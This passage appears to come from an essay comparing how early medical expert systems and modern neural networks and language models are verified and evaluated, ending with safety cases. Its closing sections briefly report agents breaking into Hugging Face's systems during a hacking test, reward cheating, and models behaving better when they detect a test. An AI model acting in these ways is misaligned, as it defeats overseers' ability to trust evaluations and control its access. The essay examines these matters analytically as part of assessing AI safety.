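| Image classifiers: 17 or 19 convolutional layers | Same label after small changes to the image | 200 | 127 | 33 |
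| Vision transformers: 2 or 3 layers | Same label after small changes to the image | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier: 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Verification tools have improved considerably since the first attempts at the 186 checks on the collision-avoidance networks. Those attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them, with a limit of about two minutes per check.

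The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the 18 checks allowed only a single pixel to change. A network is much easier to verify when most of its inputs stay fixed. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how hard a proof was.

A proof that a label is stable also does not show that the label is right. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that one seven-layer network labels 83.5% of images correctly. When each colour value may shift by up to 2 steps out of 255, a verifier could prove that the label stays correct for only 66.0% of images. A similar network, trained to withstand shifts of up to 8 steps, labels 57.2% correctly and has proofs for 35.5%.

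Verifiers have faults too. One entrant, an early prototype, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, compared with 123 for the winner. This result needs confirmation because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The benchmark was also unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

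### Whether complete coverage survives

ONCOCIN's table covered every combination of the values its rules used. Complete coverage is still possible, and in one respect better, for small networks whose inputs have clear meanings. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs that describe the two aircraft, so an engineer can define a region in those terms and get a proof that a requirement holds at every point in it. But a verifier checks only requirements that someone thought to state, just as Lockheed's EVA relied on declarations of incompatible facts. ONCOCIN's table showed the oncologist which dose each kind of patient would get, so she could notice a bad one she had not thought to forbid.

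With images, coverage shrinks to a small neighbourhood around each test image. A new patient's scan will almost certainly fall outside all of them.

Language models cannot be tested on every case, because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, builds text from 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ten tokens can form about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. A verifier could avoid trying prompts one at a time if somebody could describe the relevant ones as a region, but nobody knows how to define, for example, the region of clinical notes that describe poor kidney function.

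The sentence filters in the table are an attempt to get around this. Researchers took sentences from sets that included questions to medical chatbots, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers. They then checked whether a small network gave the same class to every point in the smallest box that held a sentence's rewordings. For 61% of the boxes, it did not. Even a proof would cover only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers. A patient's own wording might also fall outside the box, and a point that the network puts in a different class may not correspond to any sentence.

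*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to check whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt shift very slightly. At a shift of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples using a safety multiplier of 1.5, which enlarges the error bounds. Some of these certificates were wrong. Raising the multiplier to 2.0 removed the errors in all 450 checks but reduced the share of samples certified to 40%. Adjusting the multiplier until tests find no errors gives good evidence that the certificates are correct, but it does not prove this for untested prompts.

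Text output is also difficult to verify because an unacceptable paragraph of medical advice can't be defined as precisely as "a dose above 0.125". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys methods for verifying the plans of language-model agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks). It places the field three to four years behind the verification of other neural networks and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

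### Blinded comparisons with clinicians

Hospitals cannot prove that a language model's medical advice is correct, so they have to judge it by testing the model on cases. Several recent tests follow the design of the third MYCIN study, using judges who do not know who or what wrote the answers.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) returned to the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases used to test INTERNIST-1. Five internists compared the published discussant's diagnoses with those of CaBot, an AI system, on 31 cases, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26%). In 44 trials on 22 of the cases, they also rated the quality of the diagnoses, the reasons for them, the citations, and how well the text would engage a learner, and CaBot scored higher on all four.

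The internists were right only 26% of the time, which is odd because judges who could not tell the texts apart would have been right about half the time. They seem to have noticed a difference and misinterpreted it, perhaps by assuming that the better-written text came from a physician. Blinding hid the labels but not the writing style, which may have influenced the ratings. The ratings also measure how good an argument seems to an internist, and a well-argued diagnosis can still differ from the one the pathologist confirmed.

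The choice of cases also limits the result, because they were the journal's usual difficult ones, with the findings already selected. Each of the 22 cases had two trials, too few to show much about how far experts would disagree. The third MYCIN study had eight judges for every case, so Letsinger could measure their disagreement.

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) describes a design closer to MYCIN's. Six physicians answered each case alone, without seeing the models' answers, and could choose cases in their own specialties where possible. Five senior clinicians rated the answers on five-point scales without knowing which came from models. The cases came from real practice, so they were less selectively chosen than a journal's puzzles, and letting physicians work in their own fields made them a stronger comparison for the models.

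The standard is the study's weak point, because a high rating meant that an answer was close to what experts expected, whether or not the treatments work. MYCIN's builders accepted the same limitation, but they could at least compare the prescriptions with the organism the hospital later identified. The study also had seven junior physicians diagnose the cases before and after seeing a model's suggestions, so any improvement could have come partly from looking at the cases a second time.

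### From written cases to the clinic

A hospital also needs to know how physicians use the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer with its cited sources, which gave 736 pairs of decisions. The researchers included wrong answers and wrong citations without warning the participants. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also made errors by following the model.

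The researchers excluded 249 of 2,207 questions because the model cited more than five passages for each, which would have taken too long to check. The model was no less accurate on the excluded questions (89.6% against 86.4%), so excluding them did not inflate its measured accuracy. But a physician in a clinic cannot skip cases with long lists of sources, and may check those lists less carefully than the participants checked shorter ones.

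The participants also had no patients in front of them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues tested a language model in real care, comparing clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool, which used an OpenAI model, read the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert if it detected a possible mistake. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

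This study gives much better evidence about use than a score on written cases, because clinicians collected the findings themselves and could ignore the alerts. The patients were whoever came to the clinics, rather than cases picked for difficulty. The evidence is still weaker than the number of visits suggests. The judges worked from the clinicians' records, which the tool also prompted clinicians to complete, so some errors may have disappeared from the notes without any change in care. OpenAI helped run the study of its own model, much as MYCIN's builders had evaluated their own system. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

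Korom and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and encouraging them to use it. ONCOCIN's builders had reached a similar conclusion. The result may therefore not carry over to a hospital that buys the same model without taking these steps.

### Test cases that the model has already seen

INTERNIST-1's builders could be sure that the program had no knowledge of the 1969 cases beyond what they had entered. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which may include published cases and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new cases, and a test of 100 cases includes 20 whose answers it learned in training. It will solve those 20 and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of 68%. A hospital that relied on this score would overestimate how well the model would do on its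 own patients.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, a prominent benchmark of programming ability built from real software problems, after finding that it had faulty tests and that material from it had leaked into training data.

Organizers can easily keep physicians from seeing a case in advance. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in Warsaw in which eight physicians first saw the cases during a single supervised session of about six hours. To check whether a model has already seen a case, the organizers would have to search its training data, which most developers do not publish. They can instead use unpublished hospital records or cases that appeared after the developer collected the data. If a model does much better on older cases than on newer ones, a likely cause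 is that it saw the older cases in training, although the newer cases may be harder. Unpublished cases stop being secret if the organizers send them to a company that trains on its users' data.

### Models that developers replace within months

Slow evaluations caused few problems for MYCIN's builders, because they controlled the program and could keep the version being tested. A company may replace a language model several times a year, so by the time a careful trial is published, hospitals may no longer use the model it tested. Spitzer and colleagues' trial with radiologists appeared in 2026 but tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

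Retraining can change a network's answer to any case, so results for the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. A hospital that has counted hundreds of cases without a serious error has to start counting again when the model changes. It can make this manageable by contracting for a fixed version and keeping a private set of cases to test each replacement. It would also have to repeat any trial with clinicians, or accept the risk that they respond differently to the new model's advice.

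### Safety cases

All of this evidence is partial, and somebody has to decide whether it justifies using the system. A safety case sets out that reasoning in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but that their use for the most advanced AI systems is still debated.

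MYCIN never had a safety case, but the main claim of one might be that MYCIN is safe for choosing the first drugs for suspected meningitis at one Stanford hospital. That claim depends on at least four others: that the program chooses about as well as specialists, that physicians enter the findings correctly, that they notice when its advice is bad, and that somebody keeps the rules up to date. The third MYCIN study supports the first, based on ten patients, but the group had little or no evidence for the rest. Anyone writing the safety case would have to collect more evidence or make a narrower claim, such as that the program is safe for research on past cases.

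The MYCIN group's nine stages of evaluation set the order in which builders should gather evidence. A safety case adds an explicit argument that the evidence is enough for a particular use. The two fit together well, since a builder could revise the safety case before each new stage. But the author of a safety case wants others to accept it, so it needs a reviewer with no stake in the release.

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for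 aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for training models to act as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and have a system that pauses a run when it detects dangerous behaviour. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not make the reasoning less faithful. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so a hospital could not use them to judge whether a model is safe to use.

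Assurance starts so early because the tests themselves have become dangerous. MYCIN could not hurt a patient until a physician acted on its advice, so its builders could run as many test cases as they liked. In July 2026, agents using OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Staged evaluation depends on the early stages being harmless, so for such models the developer needs an argument for safety before the first stage.

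In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a combination of the two approaches. The company had introduced safety cases, and a model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it outside sandboxed research and another before its public release. OpenAI reported that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its standards. These reviews resemble the MYCIN group's stages, but they control how much access a model has, whereas the earlier stages tested MYCIN's advice and then whether users accepted the system. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the main reviewers are not independent of the developer.

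The guidelines also recommend tracking whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. MYCIN applied the same rules to a test case as to a real patient, but a model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass every stage of an evaluation and still act differently in use. A safety case that relied on those results would need evidence that the model had not behaved better because it detected the test.
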